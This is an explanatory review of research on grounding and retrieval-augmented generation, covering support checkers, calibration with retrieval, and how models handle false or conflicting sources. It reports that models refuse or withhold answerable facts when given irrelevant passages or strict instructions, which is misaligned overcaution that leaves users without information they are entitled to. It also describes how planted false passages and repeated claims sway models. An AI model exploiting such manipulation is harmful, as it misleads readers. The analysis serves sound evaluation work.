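The standard test of support checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so random guessing scores about 50%.

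Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that a checker their company sells scored 79.5% on a benchmark of eleven datasets. The checker combines three models' judgements and accepts that a document contradicts a claim only if two of them agree. As of November 2026, the best published rival also scored 79.5%, and the next four scored 78.5% to 79.0%. Scores vary greatly with the material, and the leading systems all score about 60% on ExpertQA, one of the eleven datasets.

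The table applies Hobbs and Hinson's average rates to 100 hypothetical claims, 11 of which are unsupported. Auditors found the same share of unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews. The frontier model's rates come from a sample of about a tenth of the test.

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Unsupported claims released, per 100 | Supported claims withheld, per 100 |
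|---|---|---|---|---|
| One low-cost model | 89.1% | 66.6% | 3.7 | 9.7 |
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 2.5 | 16.1 |
| One frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 2.3 | 18.1 |

Every checker withholds most unsupported claims, but more than half of the claims it withholds are supported. Per 100 claims, the stricter checkers release about one fewer unsupported claim than the low-cost model and withhold six to eight more supported ones. The benchmark does not include AI Overviews, so these rates may not apply to them, but the pattern is likely wherever supported claims are much more common than unsupported ones.

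A single accuracy figure can hide how often a system lets unsupported claims through. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. The two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy on 495 claims, 73.8% for Astra and 73.3% for Jev, but Astra let through 14.1% of the unsupported claims and Jev let through 23.2%. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about $0.05, so many developers will be tempted to use Jev even though it lets through more unsupported claims.

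Missing support is also harder for checkers to detect than contradiction. On a benchmark of legal claims, *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) reports that the model glm-4.7 wrongly accepted 1.18% of claims that a court decision contradicted, but 9.55% of claims that the decision did not mention. A checker can detect a contradiction by finding one specific sentence, but it has to check the whole document to establish that support is missing.

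A single wrong detail in a long summary is hard to catch for a similar reason. On one set of news summaries, the low-cost model caught 21 of 57 unsupported claims and GauntletScore caught 33. Much of the gain came from reading the summaries one sentence at a time, which supports splitting a draft into small claims before checking it.

### An instruction compared with an enforced check

Many systems rely on an instruction such as "answer only from these documents". *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested such an instruction on three-part questions, where the reference material often covered only one or two parts. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. With it, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. The effect is very large, though the pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person.

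The remaining errors were subtler. The models overstated the material, for instance by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". A stronger model, used as a judge, found unsupported content in 17% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's. These cases are difficult to judge, and the stronger model agreed with Mohammadi's own labels on 22 of 30 sampled parts.

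An instruction to use only the context can also make a model withhold too much. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that, when given this instruction, withheld facts that it could recall correctly without documents. Nor does an instruction guarantee that the documents support what the model says. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 test by the company Vectara, which counts anything that the document does not support as a hallucination. In that test, the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a document they were given.

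An enforced check runs on every draft, whether or not the model follows its instructions, and can record why it removed a claim. Developers need to know whether the model abstained or the check blocked its answer before deciding what to fix, and the two can look the same from outside without that record. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates cases in which a model judged the evidence insufficient from those in which a validation rule overrode its verdict.

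A system can use both the instruction and the check, but a good instruction makes the check less worthwhile. Suppose the instruction reduces unsupported claims from 11 to 2 per 100. At the rates in the table, GauntletScore would then withhold about 18 supported claims to catch 1.5 unsupported ones. With a reliable model, it therefore seems better to send flagged claims to a stronger model or a person for review than to delete them automatically. Automatic deletion makes more sense when the model often goes beyond its documents or when an unsupported claim could do serious harm.

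### Unsupported does not mean false

The claim that the medicine has been on sale since 2011 may be true, but the leaflet doesn't mention it. Under the usual convention, which Do Rosario and Atef follow, such a claim counts as unsupported. A system that withholds it should therefore tell the reader that its sources don't cover the point, not that the claim is wrong.

Models sometimes treat an item's absence from their documents as evidence that it does not exist. Thakur and colleagues asked how much protection copper horse armor gives in *Minecraft*. The searchable documents predated this item and listed only other kinds of horse armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would therefore give 0 points, when the correct figure is 4. Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's response a premise denial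 and do not count it as an abstention.

In the opposite case, a document supports a false claim. If the leaflet misprints the dose, a claim that repeats the misprint still scores 0.96. A sufficiency check would not catch the error either, because Joren and colleagues' definition requires only an answer that is plausible, even if it is false.

Setiawan tested this by editing passages so that they supported a wrong answer. For example, in a passage that answered a question about who sang a particular song, Setiawan replaced the singer's name, Tami Lynn, with Anne Archer. The three small models that had almost always abstained when the answer was missing now answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. The prompt had told the models to abstain if the context did not contain enough information. The altered passages did contain enough, so the models were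 following the instruction when they answered.

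## Does retrieval make a model's stated confidence more accurate?

Checking a claim against documents can't reveal errors in the documents, so a reader may look to the model's stated confidence for a warning. Retrieval can make that confidence more accurate by improving the model's judgement of its answers or by making more of the answers right. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer. If retrieval raises its accuracy from 40% to 80%, its expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.55 to 0.15, but its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. Much of the measured improvement appears to come from higher accuracy in this way.

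### Calibration with and without documents

In the NOVA study, Liu and colleagues asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer questions from four datasets and state their confidence. The models received three Wikipedia passages per question, found by either BM25 or Contriever, an embedding index. When prompted to reason step by step, every model had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.4. The error was smallest on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions (0.17 to 0.27), and largest on Bamboogle, whose questions require combining facts (0.57 to 0.76).

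The same models were worse calibrated without retrieval, so these figures don't show that retrieval damages calibration. The table gives average ECE with a simpler prompt.

| Model | No retrieval | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.538 | 0.455 | 0.472 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.576 | 0.463 | 0.517 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.563 | 0.418 | 0.429 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 0.682 | 0.520 | 0.548 |

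Liu and colleagues suggest that related passages may help a model detect gaps in its knowledge. They did not test this, and higher accuracy alone could produce the same drop.

Larger models show the same tendency. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) gave three models up to three batches of passages per question, mixing supporting passages with distractors. ECE fell from 0.442 with no passages to 0.154 with all three batches for Mistral Small 4, from 0.277 to 0.061 for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 0.255 to 0.128 for Qwen3-235B. Chhikara used passages that the datasets label as supporting, so they were probably better than those a live search would find.

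### What the other passages do

Liu and colleagues tested what worsens calibration by giving models a passage that supports the right answer, either alone or with two others written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The added passages were irrelevant, related to the question but unhelpful, or contradictory (supporting a wrong answer). The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four datasets and the possible positions of the correct passage.

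| Passages in the prompt | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage only | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| Right passage and two related ones | 0.142 | 0.580 |
| Right passage and two irrelevant ones | 0.163 | 0.549 |
| Right passage and two contradictory ones | 0.492 | 0.504 |
| Irrelevant passages only | 0.273 | 0.738 |

The paper reports that contradictory passages raised ECE by 31.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 35.1% in the DeepSeek model based on Llama, averaged over two datasets. The detailed results indicate that these are percentage points, so ECE rose by about 0.32 and 0.35, roughly quadrupling. Average confidence barely changed, so the models gave many more wrong answers with about the same confidence as before.

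Models given two false passages and one true one stated the same confidence as when they had only the true passage. Wrong answers are understandable under those conditions, but confidence should have fallen. Irrelevant passages raised average confidence even though they contained no information about the question. They harmed calibration much less than contradictory passages did, especially in the DeepSeek model, whose average ECE rose only from 0.108 to 0.121.

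Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found that one supporting passage could greatly improve calibration, even when mixed with nine irrelevant ones. They tested a Llama model on English questions and a Qwen model on Chinese ones. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for confidence measured by agreement among 16 sampled answers and for confidence the model stated with its answer.

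| Confidence signal | No passages | Ten irrelevant passages | One supporting, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, English | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Agreement, Chinese | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Stated confidence, English | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Stated confidence, Chinese | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |

Raising the number of irrelevant passages from nine to nineteen barely changed the agreement scores. However, the Brier score also improves when a model answers more accurately. A model that is right 97% of the time and always states 100% confidence scores 0.03, so part of the improvement must come from the supporting passage making the questions easy.

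Zhou and colleagues conclude that irrelevant passages alone severely harm calibration, but their results only partly support this. Agreement became a worse signal on the English questions and barely changed on the Chinese ones. Stated confidence became more accurate in both languages, by a wide margin in English.

These scores also exclude refusals, which irrelevant passages made much more common. In a separate comparison, Qwen refused 3% of questions without passages and 36% with ten irrelevant ones. It refused about the same share of the questions it could have answered from memory. The scores in different columns therefore cover different sets of answers, and stated confidence may have become more accurate partly because the models refused questions on which they would have been overconfident. When Zhou and colleagues included refusals, Qwen's overall Brier score worsened from 0.245 to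 0.325.

The two studies' results are compatible because they used different baselines. Zhou and colleagues compared a mixed set of passages with no passages, while Liu and colleagues compared it with the right passage alone. In the NOVA results, Llama's ECE was 0.538 without retrieval and 0.163 with one right and two irrelevant passages, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding. Even irrelevant passages alone gave a lower ECE than no passages, although those figures come from separate runs. Zhou and colleagues' test contained no passages written to support a wrong answer, and such contradictions caused most of the harm to calibration in NOVA. A real search can return any of these mixtures and often misses the supporting passage, which probably explains much of the poor calibration with real retrieval.

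### Training for noisy passages

Liu and colleagues also trained the models to handle these mixtures, using about 2,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each model answered every question 16 times, judging the passages before giving an answer and a confidence. A program kept the responses in which the model judged the passages correctly, ignored irrelevant ones, and relied on memory when no passage helped or the passages conflicted. For each question, it then chose the response whose confidence came closest to the outcome.

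Average ECE across the four models fell from 0.405 to 0.296, which the paper reports as a 10.9% gain. With passages retrieved by Contriever, it fell from 0.49 to 0.30. This is a substantial improvement, but an ECE of 0.30 is still poor. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 percentage points in three models and fell by about 5 in Llama.

Putting the same rules in a prompt reduced ECE about half as much as training did. But the prompt lowered average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.64, while training raised it to 0.73. The prompt seems mainly to have made the models less confident overall, whereas training also helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

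### Agents that browse the web

Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) report in *BrowseComp-ZH* that search increases calibration error. Their benchmark has 289 questions and is a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test whether agents can find facts that are hard to find online but easy to verify. They report that BrowseComp showed the same trend. In their example, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose from 0.59 to 0.65 with search, while its accuracy fell from 23% to 8%.

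The full results don't support a general rule. The nine search products had an average calibration error of 0.49, compared with 0.67 for the fifteen models without search. OpenAI's Deep Research had both the lowest error, at 0.09, and the highest accuracy, at 43%. The products and models differ in more than access to search, so these averages don't show whether retrieval improves calibration.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests the same model on a fixed collection of documents and changes only the retriever. With a better retriever, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 15% to 35% and its calibration error fell from 0.69 to 0.55. The choice of model affected calibration error more than the retriever did, as OpenAI's o3 had an error of only 0.13 with the weaker retriever.

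An agent's stated confidence can be badly calibrated and still help rank its answers. In *BrowseConf* (2025), answers given with 90% to 94% confidence were right at most 53% of the time. But answers given with less than 70% confidence were almost never right, and those given with more than 95% confidence were right more than twice as often as the average.

Search can also make a model state higher confidence in the answers it still gets wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that a small Qwen model got wrong whether or not it could search. On one dataset, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% without search, 90% with search and 95% after reinforcement learning had trained it to search. On competition mathematics problems, access to a program that runs code instead lowered confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 92%, and to 87%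 after training.

Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that faulty code often produces an error message, while a search returns pages whether or not they answer the question. The model may then become more confident just because it has searched. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

Overall calibration can improve even while wrong answers become more confident. On 1,000 short factual questions, the same search-trained model got 35% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.610 when it used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and 76% right with an ECE of 0.213 when it used a live web search service. Both results imply an average confidence of roughly 96% or 97%, so calibration improved because more answers were correct.

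Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents with a reward for accurate confidence. The reward formula from Damani and colleagues reduced this model's ECE on the Wikipedia version to 0.027, but its accuracy fell to 21%. Under that formula, when the stated confidence is 0%, a right answer earns no more than a wrong one. A revised reward, which gives every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0, kept accuracy at 37% and reduced ECE to 0.192. AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76, so the training also made the model's confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

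More recent tests suggest that the problem still matters. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean browsing benchmark from June, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at about 46%, so many of its answers were wrong and needed a warning. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a forecasting test, search helped with economics and sport but often made no difference or hurt in politics and in science and technology. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5, but they too will need testing on the kinds of questions they are meant to answer.

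### Should confidence decide when to search?

Yona and colleagues argue that retrieval makes self-assessment more important, because the system must decide when to search and which information to trust. They warn that a model with poor self-assessment may search too little or too much. A benchmark that scores only final answers can hide this weakness, because good search results may make up for it. They therefore want tests to penalise an agent for looking up facts it can already recall, or for accepting a source that conflicts with those facts, even if the final answer is right.

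The simplest way to use a model's self-assessment is to search only when its stated confidence is low, but that confidence usually needs correcting first. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) estimates whether a model can answer without retrieval by adjusting its stated confidence to match how often its past answers at that confidence level were correct. On PopQA, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.618 to 0.029.

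Chhikara tested whether such a correction leads to better decisions. He recorded each model's answer and confidence before retrieval and after each of three batches of passages. He replayed these records through a gate that released an answer if confidence was at least 70% and otherwise retrieved the next batch. If confidence was still too low after the third batch, the system gave no answer. Every version of the gate used the same answers and passages, so any difference between versions came from the confidence scores alone.

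The table shows the percentage of all questions answered correctly, with the average number of retrievals in brackets. MuSiQue's questions, like HotpotQA's, require combining facts.

| Model and questions | No retrieval | Gate on stated confidence | Gate on corrected confidence | Always three retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 39.1 | 42.1 (0.07) | 46.3 (2.44) | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS, HotpotQA | 51.6 | 70.7 (0.44) | 78.7 (1.43) | 89.3 |
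| Qwen3, HotpotQA | 43.8 | 60.9 (0.42) | 75.9 (1.40) | 87.5 |
| Mistral, MuSiQue | 10.6 | 15.9 (0.26) | 3.3 (2.92) | 54.9 |
| GPT-OSS, MuSiQue | 21.0 | 45.6 (1.16) | 28.9 (2.59) | 61.7 |
| Qwen3, MuSiQue | 13.1 | 41.7 (1.10) | 38.8 (2.14) | 60.3 |

Always retrieving three times gave the most right answers in every case. Mistral's stated confidence was so high that it almost never searched, and it missed about half of the HotpotQA answers it could have got right. This is the danger that Yona and colleagues describe. A system that always searches avoids it without any self-assessment.

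Correcting the confidence made the gate more cautious, sometimes far too cautious. Chhikara had fitted the correction to answers given before retrieval, when high stated confidence was often wrong. After three batches, high confidence was more often justified, but the correction still lowered it. At that stage, Mistral's ECE was 0.154 with its stated confidence and 0.230 with the corrected confidence. The correction also made calibration worse for the other two models after the third batch, though it had helped after the first two. A developer would need to fit a separate correction for each stage of the search.

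The cautious gate can still be the better choice when errors are harmful. On MuSiQue, GPT-OSS with corrected confidence gave 29 right and 7 wrong answers per 100 questions and left 64 unanswered. Always searching gave 62 right and 38 wrong. If a right answer earns one point, the gate scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than about one point. The study did not test combining the two approaches by searching every time and using confidence only to decide whether to release the final answer.

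Another problem with using confidence to decide whether to search again is that it estimates whether the current answer is right, not whether another search would improve it. Searching can't correct an answer with 30% confidence if no available page contains the fact, but a single passage may be enough to correct one with 75% confidence. On average, 17.7% of Chhikara's retrievals turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 3.6% did the reverse.

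That favourable balance depends on how good the passages are. Chhikara's batches included labelled evidence, whereas a live search may return nothing useful, and DeepSeek-R1 lost two thirds of its accuracy when it searched the web. Always searching therefore looks like a good default when the collection is reliable and searching uses few resources. The case for self-assessment is stronger after the search, when the model has to decide what to believe and whether to answer.

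### When to fall back on memory

Under NOVA's rule for conflicting passages, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given without them. In one example, three passages named different home planets for an alien in *The Simpsons*. Llama chose a wrong one with 80% confidence before training, but stated only 10% confidence afterward. Using the trained model's responses only for questions with at least two highly relevant passages, where conflicts can arise, reduced Llama's average ECE from 0.411 to 0.336.

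Liu and colleagues defend the rule as a cautious way to set confidence, not as the best way to find the truth. They concede that one of the conflicting passages may be right and that the model's memory may be outdated, especially for rare or recent facts. Those are the facts for which people most need retrieval. For example, if a company has just changed its chief executive, old and new articles will disagree, and a model that falls back on memory may confidently name the former one.

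The rule also assumes that the model's confidence is accurate without documents, but the NOVA models were worst calibrated without them. Training can compensate by selecting responses whose confidence matches their correctness, which a prompt that only tells the model to trust its memory can't do.

Zhou and colleagues tested a more selective fallback to the model's memory. Their system measures the model's uncertainty without documents and how much that uncertainty changes when documents are added. It answers from memory only if these measurements suggest that the model can answer correctly without documents. Otherwise, it uses a threshold to decide whether to refuse. In a model without extra training, this raised the share of right answers and justified refusals from 44% with a threshold alone to 52%. Refusals of questions that the model could answer fell from 77% to 28%. But every passage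 in this test was irrelevant, so memory was always the better source.

Neither version protects against errors when the model is confident in an outdated memory. When passages conflict, a system could instead lower its confidence, tell the reader that the sources disagree, and look for dates or other evidence that might show which is right. This takes more work than falling back on memory, but it doesn't discard a correct passage just because the search also found a wrong one.

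## What happens when a retrieved source is wrong?

A support checker tests only whether the retrieved document supports a claim, so it accepts any error the document contains, such as a misprinted dose in a leaflet. Grounding therefore makes an answer only as reliable as its sources. If the sources are right on 90% of the points an answer takes from them, about 90% of the claims that pass a perfect checker will be true. Improving the checker can't raise that figure, because the remaining errors are in the documents.

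In 2024, Google's AI summaries advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) presumes that the search had returned erroneous or satirical pages. Such answers can be fully grounded in their sources. A page that recommends glue on pizza as a joke still supports that advice, and comparing the answer with the page doesn't reveal the joke. The model can then avoid the error only by using its own knowledge that people shouldn't eat glue.

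Retracted scientific papers are harder to catch because their findings can still look plausible. A 100-word passage from the middle of a paper might not include the retraction notice, so a system has to look up the paper's status separately.

### A false document against a correct memory

ClashEval tests whether a model relies on its own knowledge when a document contradicts it. Wu and colleagues collected more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contains the answer. They then altered the answer in the passage by increasing amounts. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, invented or comical ones. Each model answered each question once from memory and once with the passage provided.

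The table covers the cases in which only one of the two was right. The remaining replies matched neither the memory nor the passage.

| Model | Only memory right: followed the passage | Only memory right: kept its answer | Only passage right: followed the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% |
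| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% |

The paper's headline figure, that models override correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, holds for only two of the six models tested. The models are now old, and the test contains far more false passages than an ordinary search would return, so the rates don't show how often assistants mislead people. The results are still evidence that following documents closely can be a weakness. GPT-4o and Claude Opus used correct passages equally well, but GPT-4o followed false ones about twice as often.

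### What sways the choice

Models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from the truth. In one example, a page gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of a drug, and GPT-4o's answer from memory was 20 mg. When the page was changed to say 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45, but when it was changed to 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20. It also accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but not "Sandy Bubbleyumya". The models mainly reject errors that a careful reader would also notice, and both are more likely to miss a smaller error, such as a dose that is 50% too high.

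Wu and colleagues also found that confidence mattered, measuring it by the probability of the tokens in the model's answer from memory. For every 10-percentage-point rise in that probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the passage, depending on the subject. That is sensible, but it gives little protection on obscure facts, where people most need retrieval. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), a study of conflicts in two languages, found that models handled misleading evidence best when they had already learned the fact in both languages, and worst when they had learned it in neither.

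According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), models were least likely to change their answers to match the text they were given when the fact was disputed or changes over time. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted the models' behavior better than how well known it was. This is unhelpful, because the chance that a fact has changed is a good reason to consult a document.

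Whether a model follows a wrong source can depend on how the passage is written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two older experiments. In the first, researchers only swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In the second, researchers used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

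Newer models have this problem too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also cites a test in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt contained highly plausible text that conflicted with it. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, and the test used conflicts chosen to be convincing, but the drop is so large that it would be unwise to assume greater knowledge alone protects a model.

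The prompt also affects how closely a model follows a retrieved passage. In ClashEval, GPT-4 followed the passage more when told to rely on nothing else than when invited to use its judgement. This kind of instruction worked well against unsupported claims in Mohammadi's test, but it therefore also makes a model more likely to repeat a document's mistakes. A developer has to decide whether unsupported claims or mistakes copied from documents are more likely with their collection.

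### Using the model's confidence to choose

Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy outside the prompt. The system compares the token probabilities of the model's answer from memory and its answer based on the passage, then returns the answer with the higher probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%.

Comparing the probabilities directly favors the answer from the passage, because almost any answer copied from a passage gets a high probability. A second version therefore compares how each answer's probability ranks among answers from the same source. Suppose an answer from memory has a probability of 0.70, higher than 80% of answers from memory, and the answer from the passage has 0.95, higher than only 30% of answers from passages. The system then returns the answer from memory. With this version, accuracy rose to 75.4%.

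These accuracy figures give equal weight to conflicts in which memory was right and conflicts in which the passage was right. With the method, GPT-4o followed a false passage against correct knowledge in about 21% of cases instead of 61%, but it kept a wrong memory despite a correct passage in 17% of cases instead of 4%. Ignoring replies that matched neither, the method helps only when memory is right in more than about a quarter of conflicts. Memory may be right less often than that when the collection is well kept. On news questions, for example, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time from memory and 97% of the time with a correct passage.

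Researchers have also tried to control whether a model relies on its memory or the retrieved document by adjusting its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads seemed to increase reliance on memory, and others on the document. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) recounts later work that found heads can switch roles when the conflict between memory and document changes slightly, so adjusting a single head is not a dependable remedy.

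### When documents disagree with one another

A search usually returns several pages, and a second page can expose an error in the first. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, the rate at which GPT-4o followed the false passage fell from 58% to 38%. Claude Opus's rate fell less, from 29% to 24%, and it also followed correct passages less often, 78% of the time instead of 90%.

Sources can disagree without any of them being wrong. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts search results into five types, and *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reproduces the definitions. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) adds ambiguous questions. The table shows what a good answer does for each type.

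| Relation between the sources | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| They agree | Gives the answer plainly |
| They complete each other, for instance because the answer depends on the city | Combines them and states the conditions |
| They concern different things with the same name | Gives each valid answer and identifies what it refers to |
| They reflect opposing opinions or research results | Sets out the positions and attributes each one |
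| Some are out of date | Prefers the newer ones and notes which are old |
| One contains a falsehood | Rejects the false claim and briefly explains why |

The last two responses follow *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025). In its test set, only 37 of 608 answerable questions involved misinformation, while 96 involved conflicting opinions or research and 145 involved outdated information. The proportions on the web will differ, but a system that looks for one false source in every disagreement would still give many bad answers.

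The system must recognise the type of conflict before it can choose the right response, and a mistake here can be worse than a vague answer. It may treat a falsehood as one respectable view among several, or mistake an opinion for a falsehood and suppress a view that the reader ought to see. *DRAGged into Conflicts* reports that models often struggled to resolve conflicts appropriately, and that prompting them explicitly about the conflict improved their answers.

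Wang and colleagues built the RAMDocs dataset to test several of these problems at once. Each of its 500 questions has one to three valid answers. The documents for a question include up to two with a planted falsehood and up to two that are irrelevant. One question asks when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor of the same name in 1956, but an altered document gives 1998. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

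Besides putting all the documents in one prompt, the researchers tried a debate between copies of the model. Each copy answers from a different document alone. Another copy summarises the answers, and the first copies can then revise theirs, for up to three rounds. The table also includes results from FaithEval, a set of questions that each have conflicting documents but only one right answer.

| Model | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, debate | FaithEval, no documents | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, debate |
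|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 34.4% | 26.7% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6% | 26.4% | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 28.0% | 31.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |

On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini did worse with the conflicting documents than with no documents. Debate helped a lot there, but it added only 2 to 6 percentage points on RAMDocs, where the system has to keep several valid answers while rejecting false ones. Debate also takes a lot of compute, since one question with five or six documents and three rounds can require about 20 model calls.

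Wang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 on questions with two valid answers, each supported by one document. When they increased the number of documents supporting the same false answer from one to three, the single-prompt method's score fell by 46%. Debate also lost accuracy but still scored higher. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the experiment shows why systems should be careful about how they weigh the number of documents behind a claim.

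### Why copies are not independent evidence

Suppose three pages name station B as the first to show *To Serve and Protect*, and one names KING-TV. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that these are the only candidates, that they start out equally likely, and that each page has an 80% chance of being right. A page that names B is then four times as likely to appear if B is right as if it is wrong, since 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the pages reached their claims independently, these factors multiply:

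odds in favour of B = (4 × 4 × 4) / 4 = 16 to 1

That makes B about 94% likely. But if two of the three pages copied the third without checking, they would have named B whether or not it was right, so they add no evidence. That leaves one source on each side, so the odds are 4 / 4, or 1 to 1, and B is 50% likely rather than 94%.

Language models are vulnerable to this mistake. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event. Because the subjects were invented, the models could not rely on memory. When each version of the detail appeared in one table, the models generally preferred a government agency's version to a newspaper's, and either of those to a version from a private person or social media user.

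The researchers then strengthened the social media side against the government side and measured how much the models' preference changed.

| How the social media claim appears | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Twice, from two different accounts | 33.9 |
| Twice, from the same account | 30.0 |
| Once, credited to two accounts | 6.2 |

In the first two arrangements, every model switched to the social media claim. Repeating one account's table had almost as much effect as adding a second account, but crediting a single table to two accounts changed little. The models evidently responded to the repeated text rather than the number of sources. Anyone who can get the same false claim onto several pages could exploit this.

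Most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when Schuster and colleagues offered it as an option, even though nothing in the tables settled the question. When the tables had no named sources, Qwen2.5 32B gave that option an average probability of 59%, but OLMo 2 32B gave it 0.2%. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so models that reason first may do better.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the bias but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B worked better. The researchers trained it to keep its answer probabilities when a table appeared twice close to those the original model gave when each table appeared once. Together with a prompt to consider the sources, this training cut the effect of repetition by 78% to 79%, even for kinds of source not included in the training. The model kept 72.5% of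 its original preference for government sources in one of the two comparisons, and that preference grew slightly in the other.

Removing duplicates before they reach the model would be simpler, and it would have solved the problem in this experiment. On the web, though, copied claims are often reworded. A filter that removes every similar passage would also discard agreement between sources that had checked the fact separately. To count independent sources properly, a system would have to trace where each page got its information, which is often unclear from the text.

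### Ranking the sources

Another remedy is to give more weight to better sources. *ConflictRAG* (2026) does this when documents contradict each other on a fact. A language model scores each document for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others, and the system favors the one that scores best overall.

The more the documents differ on a criterion, the more weight it gets. If they all score the same for authority, for example, authority gets a weight of zero. This helps to separate the documents, but a criterion can separate them well without showing which ones are correct. The paper warns that the consistency criterion may favour a wrong majority, and reports that it contributes only 2.1% to accuracy, which seems a small benefit given that it rewards copied errors.

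Schuster and colleagues found that, by default, all 13 models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Popularity may correlate with accuracy, but a widely read page can still be wrong. The researchers deliberately leave open which preferences a model should have, since institutions can err and an individual witness may know more than an agency. Ranking sources is most defensible when the developer knows the field and can state the order in advance, for instance by putting a drug's official leaflet above a forum post.

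### Showing the disagreement and naming the source

When a system can't determine which source is right, it can report the disagreement, for example by writing, "One fan site names KING-TV and a television guide names a different station." As the NOVA results showed, contradictory passages barely lower a model's stated confidence, so without such a sentence the reader may get no warning.

Under the instructions for judging search agents in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), an agent fails if its sources disagree on a core fact and it blends them into one unqualified conclusion. Differences in wording or detail don't count as conflicts. This restriction matters because an assistant that reported every small difference would make it harder to notice the disagreements that affect the answer.

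Naming the source in the sentence helps even when there is only one. If the page is wrong, "It debuted on KING-TV" is false, but "According to a fan site, it debuted on KING-TV" is still true as long as the site contains the claim. A support checker can verify that, so the assistant asserts only what the system has checked. Attribution also tells readers, most of whom don't open links, what kind of source the claim comes from.

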